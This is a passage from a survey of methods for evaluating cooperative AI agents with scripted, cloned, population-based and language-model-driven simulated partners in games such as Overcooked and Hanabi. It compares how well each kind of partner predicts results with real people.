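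Their second measure, *best-response proximity* (BR-Prox), is the tested agent's score with a partner divided by the score of that partner's best response:

$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi, p_i) = \frac{J(\pi, p_i)}{J(BR(p_i), p_i)}$$

If a helper delivers 40% of the objects, its proximity is 0.89 with a partner for whom the maximum is 45%, and 0.44 with one for whom it is 90%. By this measure, the agents Wang and colleagues tested did worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Raw scores could easily hide this, since an expert partner earns more points.

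Wang and colleagues combine the results from many partners by discarding the highest and lowest quarters and averaging the middle half. This makes the average more stable, but a helper could fail completely with four of 20 partners and its score would drop little or not at all. They also recommend publishing the spread of results, but the spread they suggest covers the same middle half.

### How a narrow test can favour the wrong helper

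Suppose that people come in two types, L and R, who need different help. Helper A scores 0.9 with type L and 0.3 with type R, while helper B scores 0.7 with both. (These figures are invented.) In a test with only an L script, A wins by 0.2. If a fraction q of real people are type R, A's average score with people is

$$0.9(1-q) + 0.3q = 0.9 - 0.6q$$

A's average falls below B's 0.7 once q is more than one third. If half of all people are type R, A averages 0.6 and B is the better choice.

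Adding noise to the L script would not reveal the problem. If random slips by the partner lowered both helpers' scores by 0.1, A would still win, by 0.8 to 0.6. Adding an R script would reveal it, but the worse helper could still get the higher average, because a test with two scripts normally weights them equally. B would win that test by 0.7 to 0.6, although A would be better if only a fifth of people were type R (0.78 against 0.7). Publishing a separate score for each type avoids this, because buyers can then weight the scores by the proportions they expect.

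Tests with a single script particularly underrate helpers that learn about their partners. A helper C might spend some time working out its partner's type and then score 0.85 with either type. In the test with only the L script, C loses to A because it spends time identifying a type that never varies. With real people, C does better than A if more than one person in 12 is type R.

Yu and colleagues' results in the onion and tomato kitchen come close to a real example. With people who preferred onions, the agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method scored 344 and Yu and colleagues' agent scored 340. With a script that only put tomatoes into pots, they scored 16 and 278 respectively. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Yu and colleagues' agent is the better choice if more than about one partner in 80 behaves like the tomato script.

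That calculation mixes results from people and from a script, and a real person who prefers tomatoes might give in and start cooking onions. But the weakness also appeared in games with people in the same kitchen. Yu and colleagues' agent was the only one of four that ever added tomatoes to a pot already partly filled with them, and the other three put the wrong ingredient into such pots more often than it did.

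In another kitchen, Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of five agents changed with the partners used to test them. Li and colleagues' agent ranked first with partners from self-play but fourth with partners selected by BR-Div.

### Repairs, and how far they reach

Designers can make scripted partners more varied by randomising the thresholds in the rules, writing several scripts or giving the partners different goals.

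Randomised thresholds are the easiest to add. In CHAIC, a designer could let one partner prefer containers to targets until 1,200 frames remain and another until 1,800 remain, instead of 1,500 for both. Each partner should keep its threshold for the whole episode, because changing it at every decision only adds noise. However, the container rule would make the two partners act differently only while between 1,200 and 1,800 frames remained, a fifth of the episode, and only when they had a free hand, no container, and both a container and a target to choose from, so the best way to help them would hardly differ.

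A library of scripts can produce much larger differences. Yu and colleagues wrote their scripts because networks trained to imitate people did not capture the range of human play. Besides the tomato script, the library includes a partner that keeps putting plates on the counters and others that split their time evenly between filling pots and delivering soup. Scripts like these are good for checking for a known weakness, and the tomato script exposed one that partners that favor onions could not.

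A library that represents people in general is harder to build. In their comparison of partner types, Wang and colleagues credit hand-written specialists with diversity, but warn that such rules are difficult to write for complex environments and "may not meet diversity requirements". Each of Yu and colleagues' scripts has one strong habit, such as covering the kitchen with plates, which few people would do. Rahman and colleagues, following Stone and colleagues, count only partners with whom some helper could do reasonably well. This excludes hopeless partners but doesn't show how common the rest are among people.

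Varying the partner's goals takes less work per partner. CHAIC already does this in a limited way by changing the target objects. Yu and colleagues, and later Wang and colleagues, go further and vary the partner's preferences. The designer lists events, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and gives each one a positive or negative reward. The partner then learns to play from those rewards through reinforcement learning, so nobody has to write its rules, but its range of behavior still depends on the hand-written list. Wang and colleagues also keep the game's own reward so that partners don't sabotage the task, and they limit how many of the listed events carry a reward for each partner. They test each agent with 20 or 30 partners per kitchen, including less skilled versions saved earlier in training.

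If a partner can like, dislike or ignore each of ten events, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sets of preferences. Many of these lead to the same behaviour, because one way of playing can be the best for many different sets. Yu and colleagues removed the duplicates before training their agent. When they left the duplicates in, the pool had 54 partners instead of 36, but the agent did worse in two of the three kitchens they tried.

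All 59,049 combinations also concern the same ten events. A partner who steps aside whenever the helper comes near will appear only if stepping aside happens to suit some other preference, or if the designer counted it as an event. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant events are "hard to exhaust", and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing them requires knowledge of the task.

Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some reward would lead a partner to play that way. This doesn't remove the limit, because the proof allows any reward, while the practical method uses only weighted counts of the listed events. The proof also applies only to people who are consistent and don't adapt. This excludes anyone who changes their mind, learns during the session or makes room for a helper that always walks counter-clockwise.

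Designers can combine these repairs, and testing with 30 varied partners is better than testing with one. But the partners will still differ mainly in the ways their designers thought of, and a helper may fail with real people because of habits that nobody listed. Du and colleagues' suggestion to use a language model is appealing because the model has learned from descriptions of far more habits than any designer would write down, although it may also make the same few choices repeatedly.

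## How well scripted and learned partners predict results with people

The most direct way to check a simulated partner is to test the same agents with it and with people, then compare the results. Three studies of household helpers did this. Each used planners, programs that search for a series of actions leading to a goal, to control some or all of its simulated partners. All three studies have the same first author, Xavier Puig, so they are not fully independent evidence.

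### Planner-driven partners in simulated homes

In *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021), the helper first watches a simulated partner, Alice, complete a household task alone, such as putting two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table. The helper then joins Alice in a different apartment, where the two have 250 steps to reach the same goal.

Alice can't see into other rooms or closed containers. The program keeps a list of the places where each object might be and crosses off those Alice has searched. At every step, it picks one arrangement of the objects that fits the list, searches for a good order in which to do the parts of the task, and works backwards from the next part to an action Alice can take immediately. Replanning at every step lets Alice react to whatever the helper has moved. The search is limited, so the plans are reasonable but not perfect. Puig and colleagues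 preferred a planner to a network trained on recorded human play because they expected such a network to be unreliable in complex tasks where much of the home is out of sight.

Alice resembled people fairly closely when working alone. Six people controlled Alice's body through a menu of actions and finished 30 tasks in slightly fewer steps than the planner, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 11% of the time). Eight other people watched videos and rated how human the behaviour looked on a five-point scale. The planner averaged 3.38 and people averaged 3.72, which was also not a significant difference. The planner did sometimes search the rooms in an odd order.

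In *Watch-And-Help*, twelve people took the place of Alice, the simulated partner, in 90 trials with three helpers. One helper planned its actions using the goal it had inferred from a demonstration, another combined planning with a learned policy, and the third pursued a random goal. The helpers ranked in the same order with people as with Alice. Only the random-goal helper scored significantly higher with people than with Alice (p = 0.03), and the other two showed no significant difference.

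The simulated Alice makes a new plan at every step but has no way of learning that the helper has a different goal. If the helper wrongly concludes that the wine glass belongs in the dishwasher, Alice moves it back to the table, the helper takes it away again, and this can continue until time runs out. A person in the same position left the glass alone, put everything else on the table, and came back for the glass at the end.

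For the other two helpers, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the scores match. The p-value for the planning helper was 0.10, and the test statistics for all three helpers have the same sign. This suggests that people did at least slightly better than the planner with each helper.

*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with helpers that have to infer the goal during the task, without a demonstration. Ten people completed 40 trials, some alone and some with one of three helpers. The helpers again ranked in the same order, and the best one sped up the work about as much with people as with the planner (p = 0.40). But this last comparison used only ten episodes, so it could reliably detect a difference only if the average difference was about as large as its variation between episodes.

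Three helpers can be ranked in six ways, so a simulated partner that ranked them at random would match the human ranking one time in six. Both studies also included a helper with a random goal, which is easy to rank. The studies are good evidence that a planner can tell a good helper from a poor one, but weak evidence that it can rank two good ones.

In Habitat 3.0, Puig and colleagues compared two capable robots. Thirty people controlled the human figure with a mouse and keyboard, and each did ten episodes alone and ten with each robot. One robot had trained with a single learned partner and the other with three scripted partners. In simulation, both had been tested with ten partners, four planner-driven and six learned.

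| Measure | Robot trained with one partner | Robot trained with three partners |
|---|---|---|
| Success with simulated partners | 51% | 72% |
| Success with people | 100% | 100% |
| Speed with simulated partners (working alone = 100) | 106 | 102 |
| Speed with people (working alone = 100) | 134 | 123 |

Scores with simulated partners matched scores with people poorly. Every pair with a real person succeeded, and both robots saved people much more time than they saved the simulated partners.

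How well the simulation predicted the robots' ranking with people depends on the measure. It wrongly predicted that the robot trained with three partners would have a much higher success rate. The order of the robots by speed was the same in simulation as with people, but a random ranking of two robots would match half the time. The difference in speed with people was also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053), and the four-point difference in simulation was small compared with the 34-point spread in the results of the robot trained with one partner. Puig and colleagues conclude that automated tests can give "an indication of the relative ordering" of robots, but a comparison of only two robots is weak evidence even for that.

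The robot trained with one partner had learned to fetch one particular object and leave the other to its partner. If a simulated partner kept going for the same object, neither fetched the other one and the pair failed. Human partners noticed which object the robot was going for and took the other. They also stepped aside to let it pass.

### Partners that copy recorded play

Learned partners are the main alternative to scripts, and behaviour cloning is the simplest way to make one. For their 2019 Overcooked clones, Carroll and colleagues described each moment of a recorded game with 64 numbers, such as the player's distance from the nearest onion. From these numbers, a small network gives each of the six possible actions a probability. Training minimises the loss

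$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where T is the number of recorded moments, sₜ is the situation at moment t, aₜ is the action the person took, and p_θ is the probability that the network gave to that action. If the network gave it 70%, the moment adds 0.36 to the sum. If it gave it only 10%, the moment adds 2.30. To use the trained network as a partner, the researchers let it choose actions according to these probabilities.

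The clones copy fairly competent players, because Carroll and colleagues discarded games that scored less than roughly what one person could achieve alone.

A clone is reliable only in situations like those in its recordings, and its own mistakes lead it into unfamiliar ones. If it has a 1% chance at each step of doing something no recorded player did, the chance that it does so at least once in a 400-step game is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%. Some of Carroll and colleagues' clones got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers added a hand-written rule that makes a clone act at random after three steps in the same position.

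A single network trained to imitate many people also reproduces the differences between them as random behaviour. Suppose half of the recorded players always go clockwise around a kitchen and half counter-clockwise. If the 64 numbers don't distinguish the two kinds of player, the network with the lowest loss gives each direction a probability of 50%. Like the partner who tosses a coin at every fork, this clone has no habits for a helper to learn. Training a separate clone for each person would avoid this. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) considered doing so in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, but found it impractical to collect enough games from each player.

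Carroll and colleagues trained an agent with one set of clones and tested it with another, the "proxy humans". They compared it with two agents trained without human data, one by self-play and one in a group of agents that practised together. With the proxy humans, the agent trained with clones did much better than the other two. The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with clones was still significantly better overall, but by a smaller margin. It led in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other agents in the remaining two.

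Carroll and colleagues think the gap shrank because people adapt and the proxy doesn't. In one small kitchen, the agents trained without human data kept trying to take the same route to the serving counter, even when someone was in the way. People learned to keep that route clear. This raised those agents' scores more than it raised the score of the agent trained with clones, which gave people less to work around.

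The simulated test may also have favoured the agent trained with clones, because its practice partner, a clone, was so similar to its test partner, the proxy. The two partners learned from different games, but with the same method, the same 64 numbers and the same source of players. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the practice clone was probably closer to the proxy than to a real person, and they call the clone "a very poor human model" in two of the five kitchens.

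Other researchers kept using these clones as test partners. *BCR-DRL* (2024), which proposes a new way to train cooperative agents, tested its agents with the 2019 clones and cites Carroll and colleagues as having validated the clones' reliability. That citation overstates the 2019 results, though *BCR-DRL* tested only in the three kitchens where the clones were better.

### Populations of practice partners

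Designers can train agents with a varied population of artificial partners, rather than a clone that imitates people, and hope that the population covers what people do. Strouse and colleagues trained several self-play agents from different random starting points and kept half-trained copies as less skilled partners. Their method and others like it produced better results with people than training with a clone.

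In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in a more complex kitchen. They recruited 80 people online to play one-minute games of Overcooked with nine agents in two kitchens. In the kitchen that allowed both onion and tomato soup, the agent trained with a clone did better than the agents trained with three existing kinds of population. A small amount of human data seems more useful when there are more workable strategies.

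One of those populations, produced by a method called CoMeDi, contained no tomato cooks. CoMeDi looks for partners that score badly with each other, because this suggests that they follow different strategies, but it also tries to exclude partners that sabotage the game. An onion cook and a tomato cook who share a pot can leave the kitchen in a state that neither can repair. CoMeDi presumably treated this as sabotage and so avoided having both kinds of cook. The agent trained with this population never learned to use tomatoes and did poorly with people.

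Liang and colleagues' own method, GAMMA, tries to fill the gaps between the partners in a population. It trains two networks on recorded games. An encoder compresses a game τ into a short list of numbers, z, that describes the player's style. A decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. In its standard form, training of this kind maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

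The sum is the same prediction score as in behaviour cloning, except that the decoder also receives the style as input. The KL term measures how far the distribution of styles is from a standard bell curve. Penalising this distance keeps the styles close to the curve, so that a random draw from it gives a plausible new player. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If some recorded players pass onions over a counter and others carry them around it, a draw between these two styles may give a player who does some of each. The agent practises with a new draw in every game.

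Because each player keeps one style for a whole game, GAMMA avoids blending everyone into a single noisy clone. When Liang and colleagues applied it to a population made by the MEP method, the score with people in the two-soup kitchen rose from 64 to 88. The best version used a small set of human games to find the region of z where real players lie and drew practice partners from there. It beat the strongest existing method by 60% in one kitchen and 43% in the other. But GAMMA can't supply strategies missing from its data. When it learned from the population without tomato cooks, it produced none.

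Liang and colleagues also tested many of the agents with a clone as a proxy human. GAMMA improved on the original populations with both the proxy and people, and by more with people. In Carroll and colleagues' study, the better agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the clone. Tests with a clone can therefore show the right direction of a difference but exaggerate or understate its size, and finding out which requires testing some people. Liang and colleagues did not use the proxy for agents that had trained with a clone, because such agents "can easily exploit this metric" without being better with people.

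Other researchers have tried to make learned partners varied and steerable. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) links imitated behaviour in Overcooked to short first-person descriptions, such as one about grabbing onions quickly and putting speed before precision.

### Proxies built from over 100,000 games

Carroll and colleagues had around 16 games for each kitchen, while Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues had 147,621 games of Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other hints about which cards to play, and the team can score up to 25 points. A hint often means more than its literal content, so partners need shared conventions to interpret it.

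Dizdarević and colleagues first cloned the recorded players with a network that takes account of the whole game so far. They then improved the clone through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human play:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{proxy}})$$

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the proxy plays better, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the loss gives the proxy no incentive to move away from the original clone. At λ = 0, nothing in the loss discourages conventions that no human would understand. Values in between are meant to produce a partner that plays like the recorded people but handles unfamiliar situations better.

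This produced four proxies, two for games with two players and two for games with three. Dizdarević and colleagues checked how well the proxies play with the original clones, how accurately they predict human moves in games held back from training, and whether they match people on two measures of how players use hints. All three checks rely on recorded games or on clones made from them. They show that the proxies play like the recorded people, but an agent could still score differently with a live partner than with a proxy.

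Developers can train their agents on 3,079 of the human games, but the researchers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train an agent to exploit them. Developers register each evaluation in advance and then get 1,000 games, and the scores go on a public leaderboard. These restrictions are a sensible protection against the overfitting that worried Liang and colleagues, but outsiders can't inspect the proxies as they could a script.

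All the recorded games come from one website and follow conventions that its community developed. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that play still varies a lot, because the conventions are a collection of techniques that players combine in different ways. But these are strong players, who average 23.4 out of 25 in the published two-player games, and beginners would play very differently.

In a Hanabi experiment in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents and a group of human experts with more than 500 hours of experience each played with a range of partners. The AI agents scored higher overall. The human experts had a clear lead when their partners were also experts, while the AI agents tended to do better with non-experts. Each group had few games, so this pattern is uncertain. If it is real, whether the AI or the expert is the better teammate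 depends on who else is playing, and a proxy built from one community can be used to compare them only for that community.

### High scores without much cooperation

Even a simulated partner that reproduced human scores exactly could mislead, because the score measures what the pair achieves, not how well they work together. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) measures "constructive interdependence", or how much the players rely on each other's actions to reach the shared goal. An example would be passing an onion across the counter for a partner to cook. Two players who each make their own soup from start to finish don't depend on each other, even if they score well.

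One study paired leading Overcooked agents with learned models of people and with real participants. Interdependence was consistently low, even for agents that earlier studies had called cooperative because of their high scores. Teams with higher scores were not necessarily more interdependent.

When partners depend little on each other, a high score is poor evidence that an agent can cooperate when a task requires it, although working separately may be the best plan in a large kitchen with plenty of equipment. The partner may also be doing most of the work. Carroll and colleagues saw this in a kitchen where their agent had trained badly and left "most of the hard work" to the human model. Real people can hide an agent's weaknesses in the same way, so Liang and colleagues collected participants' ratings of the agents as well as the scores. One agent got high ratings in one kitchen despite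 doing poorly in the other.

### The case for scripts

People's habit of making up for an agent's faults is also a reason to use scripted partners. A person who steps aside for a robot that won't yield raises the robot's score, but a partner scripted never to step aside shows whether the robot can yield. Knott and colleagues based a testing method on this idea, modeled on the unit tests programmers use to check small parts of a program separately.

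Each of their tests puts the agent in a situation in Overcooked with a specific partner, where any sensible person would agree on what the agent should do. The agent passes if it does this within a time limit. In one test, the partner is carrying a finished soup and will only deliver it by a route the agent is blocking, so the agent has to move. In another, the partner stands still, as if the player had left the keyboard, and the agent has to take over the partner's work. Other tests leave unusual objects on the counters or put the wrong object in the agent's hands. There are ten kinds of test, each with several versions, and the researchers ran every version 50 times.

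None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. Higher scores were possible, since a hand-designed planner scored 86% on tests with unusual situations, 95% on tests with unusual partners, and 75% on tests where the agent had to remember what its partner had been doing. These results are from 2021 and don't describe current agents, but the tests revealed weaknesses that did not show up in average scores.

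Knott and colleagues started practice games from situations that had occurred between human players, instead of always from the beginning. This improved the agents' unit-test results, but their average reward with a set of 20 simulated partners stayed the same or fell. Training with a mixture of clones and planners raised the average reward without improving the unit-test results much. The researchers think this was because the 20 simulated partners were the same kind of mixture. Judging by average reward alone would have meant rejecting a useful change and overrating one that mainly suited the agents to those 20 partners.

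Knott and colleagues had first tried testing with people, but behaviour varied so much that they would have needed a very large sample. Rare failures require even larger samples. If an agent fails in a situation that comes up once in 1,000 games, a study in which 60 people play five games each has a 26% chance of including that situation, and one occurrence would be easy to miss among 300 games. If people play a million games with the agent after its release, the situation will come up about 1,000 times. A script can create it on demand and repeat it 50 times in an afternoon.

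Scripts also have practical advantages. When a test goes wrong, anyone can read the rules and see what the partner was trying to do. With a clone, it can be hard to tell whether the agent failed or the clone got stuck. A script is exactly repeatable if any random choices use the same seed. It doesn't require recordings of people, which may not exist for a new task or for a group such as wheelchair users. It also takes little compute to run. Alice's planner takes an average of 0.05 seconds to make a new plan.

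Knott and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have limits. They left out situations with several reasonable responses, which make up much of everyday cooperation. They also devised the test cases themselves, partly by watching agents play, so an agent with a perfect score could still fail in ways they hadn't anticipated. Automating the search for failures doesn't easily solve this in a cooperative game, because a program with full control of the partner could make every agent fail by having the partner block the serving counter.

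### Claims that a scripted test can support

A scripted test can show that an agent fails when its partner behaves in a particular way. If a helper waits forever beside a partner who has stopped moving, that failure matters because people do stop moving. The scripted behaviour has to be plausible, but the script doesn't have to resemble a whole person. The same test can show whether a new version of the agent has fixed the problem or introduced another.

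Scripted partners can also reveal large differences in basic competence, as they did in *Watch-And-Help*. CHAIC's oracle would probably outperform the rule-based helper with real partners too. The much smaller differences between the language-model and rule-based helpers might not hold with people, even if more episodes made them statistically certain. They can easily reverse when one helper is better suited to the script's behavior or benefits more from a partner who adapts.

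A scripted test can't establish how often an agent will succeed with people. In Habitat 3.0, agents succeeded much less often with simulated partners than with people. A scripted score still isn't a safe minimum, because people can be slower than a planner, misunderstand what the agent is doing, or have their own preferences, such as wanting tomato soup in a cooking task. Passing every scripted test also doesn't show that an agent is ready for use.

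Learned partners still need to be checked against tests with people, because clones and proxies also fail to predict some results. The test can be fairly small if its purpose is to find where the simulation goes wrong. For example, twelve people were enough to reveal that Alice would fight over a wine glass until time ran out.

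## How a language model is made to control a partner

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it can't cross a room or pick up an apple by itself. To put one in control of a partner, designers write a program that translates between the model and the game. A turn usually goes like this:

1. Code describes the partner's current situation in words, such as which room it is in, what it can see and what it is holding.
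2. Code adds this description to a prompt. The prompt also contains the goal, a profile, recent actions and messages, and a list of the actions that are possible at that moment.
3. The model writes out some reasoning, picks an action from the list and may write a message to the tested agent.
4. Code carries the action out. "Pick up the orange" becomes a series of turns, steps and arm movements.
5. The simulator updates the game, and the next turn begins with a new description.

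Researchers often use the same model for every partner and change the profile to vary its behavior. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), which proposes a framework for human-machine teams, has GPT-5-mini play several Overcooked partners with the same game manual, observations and permitted actions. Only the personality text in the profile changes, to produce habits such as handing over ingredients, starting tasks assertively or waiting cautiously. Any consistent difference between two partners in the same situation must therefore come from the profile.

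### One turn with a wheelchair user

Suppose that a language model took over CHAIC's wheelchair user, as Du and colleagues proposed. The prompt might look like this invented one:

> You are playing Rosa, who uses a wheelchair. You are collecting fruit and one book and taking them to the table in the living room. A robot is helping you. You like to finish one room before you start on the next, and you would rather do things yourself than be helped. You can reach things between 0.25 and 1.5 metres from the floor, and you can't get past furniture that blocks the way. So far, 1,400 of 3,000 frames have passed. Your last actions were to search the kitchen and pick up an apple. You are still in the kitchen, with the apple in one hand. There is an orange on the counter, two metres away, and an empty basket in the hall, six metres away. A couch blocks the living-room door, and the robot is next to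 the couch. You can (A) pick up the orange, (B) fetch the basket, (C) search the bedroom, (D) wait, or (E) send the robot a message. Explain briefly what Rosa would do and why. Then give one letter.

The model might answer that Rosa hasn't finished with the kitchen, and choose A. Code then steers the wheelchair to the counter and moves Rosa's arm. The orange is within reach, so she picks it up, and the next prompt describes her with a piece of fruit in each hand.

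CHAIC's scripted partner would have gone for the basket, because its rules still give containers priority at this point. With a different profile, such as one of someone who tires easily and likes being helped, the model might choose E and ask the robot to bring the basket, though CHAIC would need a new action for this. A test could then include several wheelchair users who act differently in the same situation.

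### The parts that remain scripted

Rosa's behaviour still depends heavily on code. Programmers decide how to describe the kitchen, which actions to list, how the wheelchair moves and when the model chooses an action. Rosa can't hand the apple to the robot or move aside to let it pass unless those actions are on the list. Most LLM-controlled partners are partly scripted in this way, which limits how much they can differ.

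A published log from *CollabBench* shows how narrow the model's choice can be. The simulated player is in a kitchen, holding a cupcake, and the list offers 17 actions, twelve of which are to check a kitchen cabinet or appliance. The tested agent has already said that it will search the kitchen and has asked the player to look in the bathroom. The model reasons that a cooperative person would follow a clear instruction, and sends the player to the bathroom. The player finds nothing there and uses a later turn to report this.

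The prompts for these players also contain fixed rules about behaviour. A player with no clear plan must follow any instructions the tested agent has given. This rule appears three times in the prompt for each game. In the household game, every player must send a message when it finds a target object or completes part of the task. In Overcooked, players should avoid choosing to wait, "regardless of your assigned personality trait".

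These rules presumably keep the games moving, but they conflict with the profiles. A loner who avoids communication has to report finds just as a talkative leader does, and a cook described as hesitant is told not to hesitate. The rule about following instructions also favours agents that give many instructions, because a real person without a plan may ignore them.

A prompt could use examples of play instead of a profile. *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model inside the tested agent to predict what its partner will do next. The prompt gives examples of earlier situations and what the partner did in each, without describing the partner's personality. A second model predicts how the game will change in response, and the agent uses both models to simulate possible futures before it acts. The predictions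 are easy to check against the partner's actual moves. A similar prompt could control a simulated partner if the examples came from a real person, but it would need recordings of that person, which designers who use profiles often don't have.

### Profiles distilled from simulated play

*CollabBench* derives its profiles from games that language models have played. It starts with the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Each trait can be low, medium or high, which allows 243 combinations. The prompts link each trait to behaviour in the game, and experts checked these links. Three models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B, then play the games with these prompts, so that the habits of one model don't dominate.

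The trait descriptions are only a starting point, because a model doesn't always act on them. The researchers cut the recorded games into short segments. An embedding model turns each segment's text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and a clustering program uses these lists to group similar segments. A language model then reads segments from each group and describes their common behaviour and personality in one sentence, or reports that they have nothing in common. The researchers remove near-duplicate descriptions and use the rest as candidate profiles.

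One profile describes a player who "acts independently, avoids communication, and focuses on completing personal tasks". This specifies the model's behavior in much more detail than "low extraversion" would.

### A filter for consistency

The next step checks whether a model with a given profile acts accordingly. Each profile controls a player for three games, and DeepSeek-V3.1 judges the play. It looks for reasoning that doesn't fit the profile, such as an anxious player who is sure of everything, and for actions that don't fit the reasoning, such as deciding to search the bathroom and then going to the kitchen. The judge gives each mismatch a severity from 1 to 5. For each of the two kinds of mismatch, the profile η gets a score:

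$$S_\eta = \frac{1}{|\Omega_\eta|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\Omega_\eta|}\left(5 - \alpha_p D_i - \alpha_p^m D_i^m + \alpha_r L_i\right)$$

Ω_η is the set of games played with the profile. Dᵢ is the total severity of the mismatches in game i, Dᵢᵐ is the severity of the worst one, and Lᵢ is the number of times the model reasoned about what to do. The three α values are weights, set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 in the household game.

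Suppose a household game has 20 reasoning steps and two mismatches, with severities of 2 and 3. Its score is 5 − 0.5 × 5 − 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 20, or 4.2. The last term compensates for the greater opportunity for mismatches in longer games. Ignoring the small term for the worst mismatch, one minor mismatch every five steps exactly cancels this bonus, so a longer game raises a player's score only if mismatches are less frequent than that. The researchers say scores lie between 0 and 5, but a 20-step game with no mismatches would score 7, so the judge presumably finds mismatches in most games.

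The final score is the average of the scores for the two kinds of mismatch. The researchers keep up to 30 of the highest-scoring profiles for each task layout, and experts check them. The benchmark uses 15 per layout.

On a sample of games, the judge's consistency ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings, so the filter seems to measure roughly what it should. But real people aren't always consistent. Someone may say they will check the fridge and then forget, or may usually be calm but panic when time runs short. A filter that penalises such behaviour may remove some of the more lifelike players.

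The evidence that filtering made the players more distinctive is also mixed. For each segment, the researchers measured what share of the most similar segments came from the same profile. After filtering, this share rose from 45% to 55% in the household game and from 57% to 68% in Overcooked. However, segments from the same profile were on average no more alike than before. Removing profiles also makes chance matches more likely, because fewer other profiles remain.

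### What the profiles did to the scores

*CollabBench* extends two existing games. The household game is a version of *Watch-And-Help* with messages, and has five tasks in two layouts each. The Overcooked version has five kitchens and adds an action for sending messages. Each layout has 15 profiles, which makes 150 test games in the household game and 75 in Overcooked.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 controlled both the player and the tested agent, adding profiles raised the average number of steps in the household game by 9.3% and cut Overcooked scores by 23.1%. The standard deviation in the household game also rose, from 13 steps to 25 or 26, depending on which of the two positions the agent played. In Overcooked, it rose from 30 points to 40 or 46.

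This pattern could arise because partners need different kinds of help or because some are worse at the game than others. A player whose profile makes it hesitate or recheck its work causes delays that even the best helper can't fully remove. Wang and colleagues' best-response measures could separate the two explanations, but the researchers don't report them.

The closest substitute is a test in which GPT-5.2 received its partner's profile, a record of the partner's previous turn, and advice on treating the partner well. In the household game, this cut the number of steps from 67 to 61 in one position and from 63 to 60 in the other. In Overcooked, it raised the score by 8 points in one position and lowered it by 2 in the other. Either partners with different profiles don't need very different help, or GPT-5.2 couldn't make much use of the information about them.

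Another measure of diversity is the number of groups found when segments of play are sorted by similarity. In the household game, players with profiles produced about 30 groups, compared with about 16 without profiles. But the segments seem to include the model's written reasoning, and the model is prompted to explain how its personality affects its decisions. Two players who go to the same cabinet but word their reasons differently could therefore count as diverse.

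To check whether the results depend on the model controlling the players, the researchers replaced DeepSeek-V3.1 with Qwen2.5-72B. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.821 in the household game and 0.753 in Overcooked, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Some of this agreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 needed an average of 43 to 108 steps, depending on the household task, so scores pooled across tasks would be correlated even if the profiles had no effect. The scores themselves can also differ greatly despite a high correlation, just as they can despite a matching ranking.

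### Realism by intuition

To analyze realism, the researchers grouped the household profiles into five types: efficient collaborators, proactive leaders, independent loners, hesitant laggards and anxious doubters. Players who communicated and divided the work did best. Hesitant players and those who avoided communication did worse, although loners could do well in tasks that required little cooperation. The researchers conclude that these results fit intuitions about how people work together.

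They did not compare the players with recorded human play, so the analysis can't show that people with these personalities would get similar results. Some of the results also follow directly from the profiles. For example, the anxious doubter's profile describes someone who keeps checking items and often drops them and picks them up again, which would slow down any game. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) more directly measures the effects of personality traits, both in simulations and with people.

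Like scripted partners, unrealistic players can still expose real weaknesses in an agent. In one Overcooked kitchen, the agent has to pass onions and dishes across a counter to its partner, who cooks. With an anxious player, DeepSeek-V3.1 covered the counter with onions and left no room for a dish, which would be a mistake with almost any partner. The player couldn't serve the soup, and the game stalled.

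### Agents tested and trained with these players

The table shows average results with the profile-driven players. Each cell gives the two positions that the tested agent can play.

| Tested agent | Household game (steps, fewer is better) | Overcooked (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67 / 63 | 135 / 137 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69 / 66 | 137 / 137 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69 / 67 | 135 / 114 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85 / 90 | 87 / 86 |
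| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 72 / 64 | 99 / 102 |
| Hand-designed planner | 66 / 68 | not tested |
| Li and colleagues' agent | not tested | 122 / 149 |

The last two agents can't read or write messages. Even so, the planner is about as fast as GPT-5.2, and in one position Li and colleagues' agent scores higher than any of the language models. An agent can evidently do well with these players without understanding what they say or what they are like.

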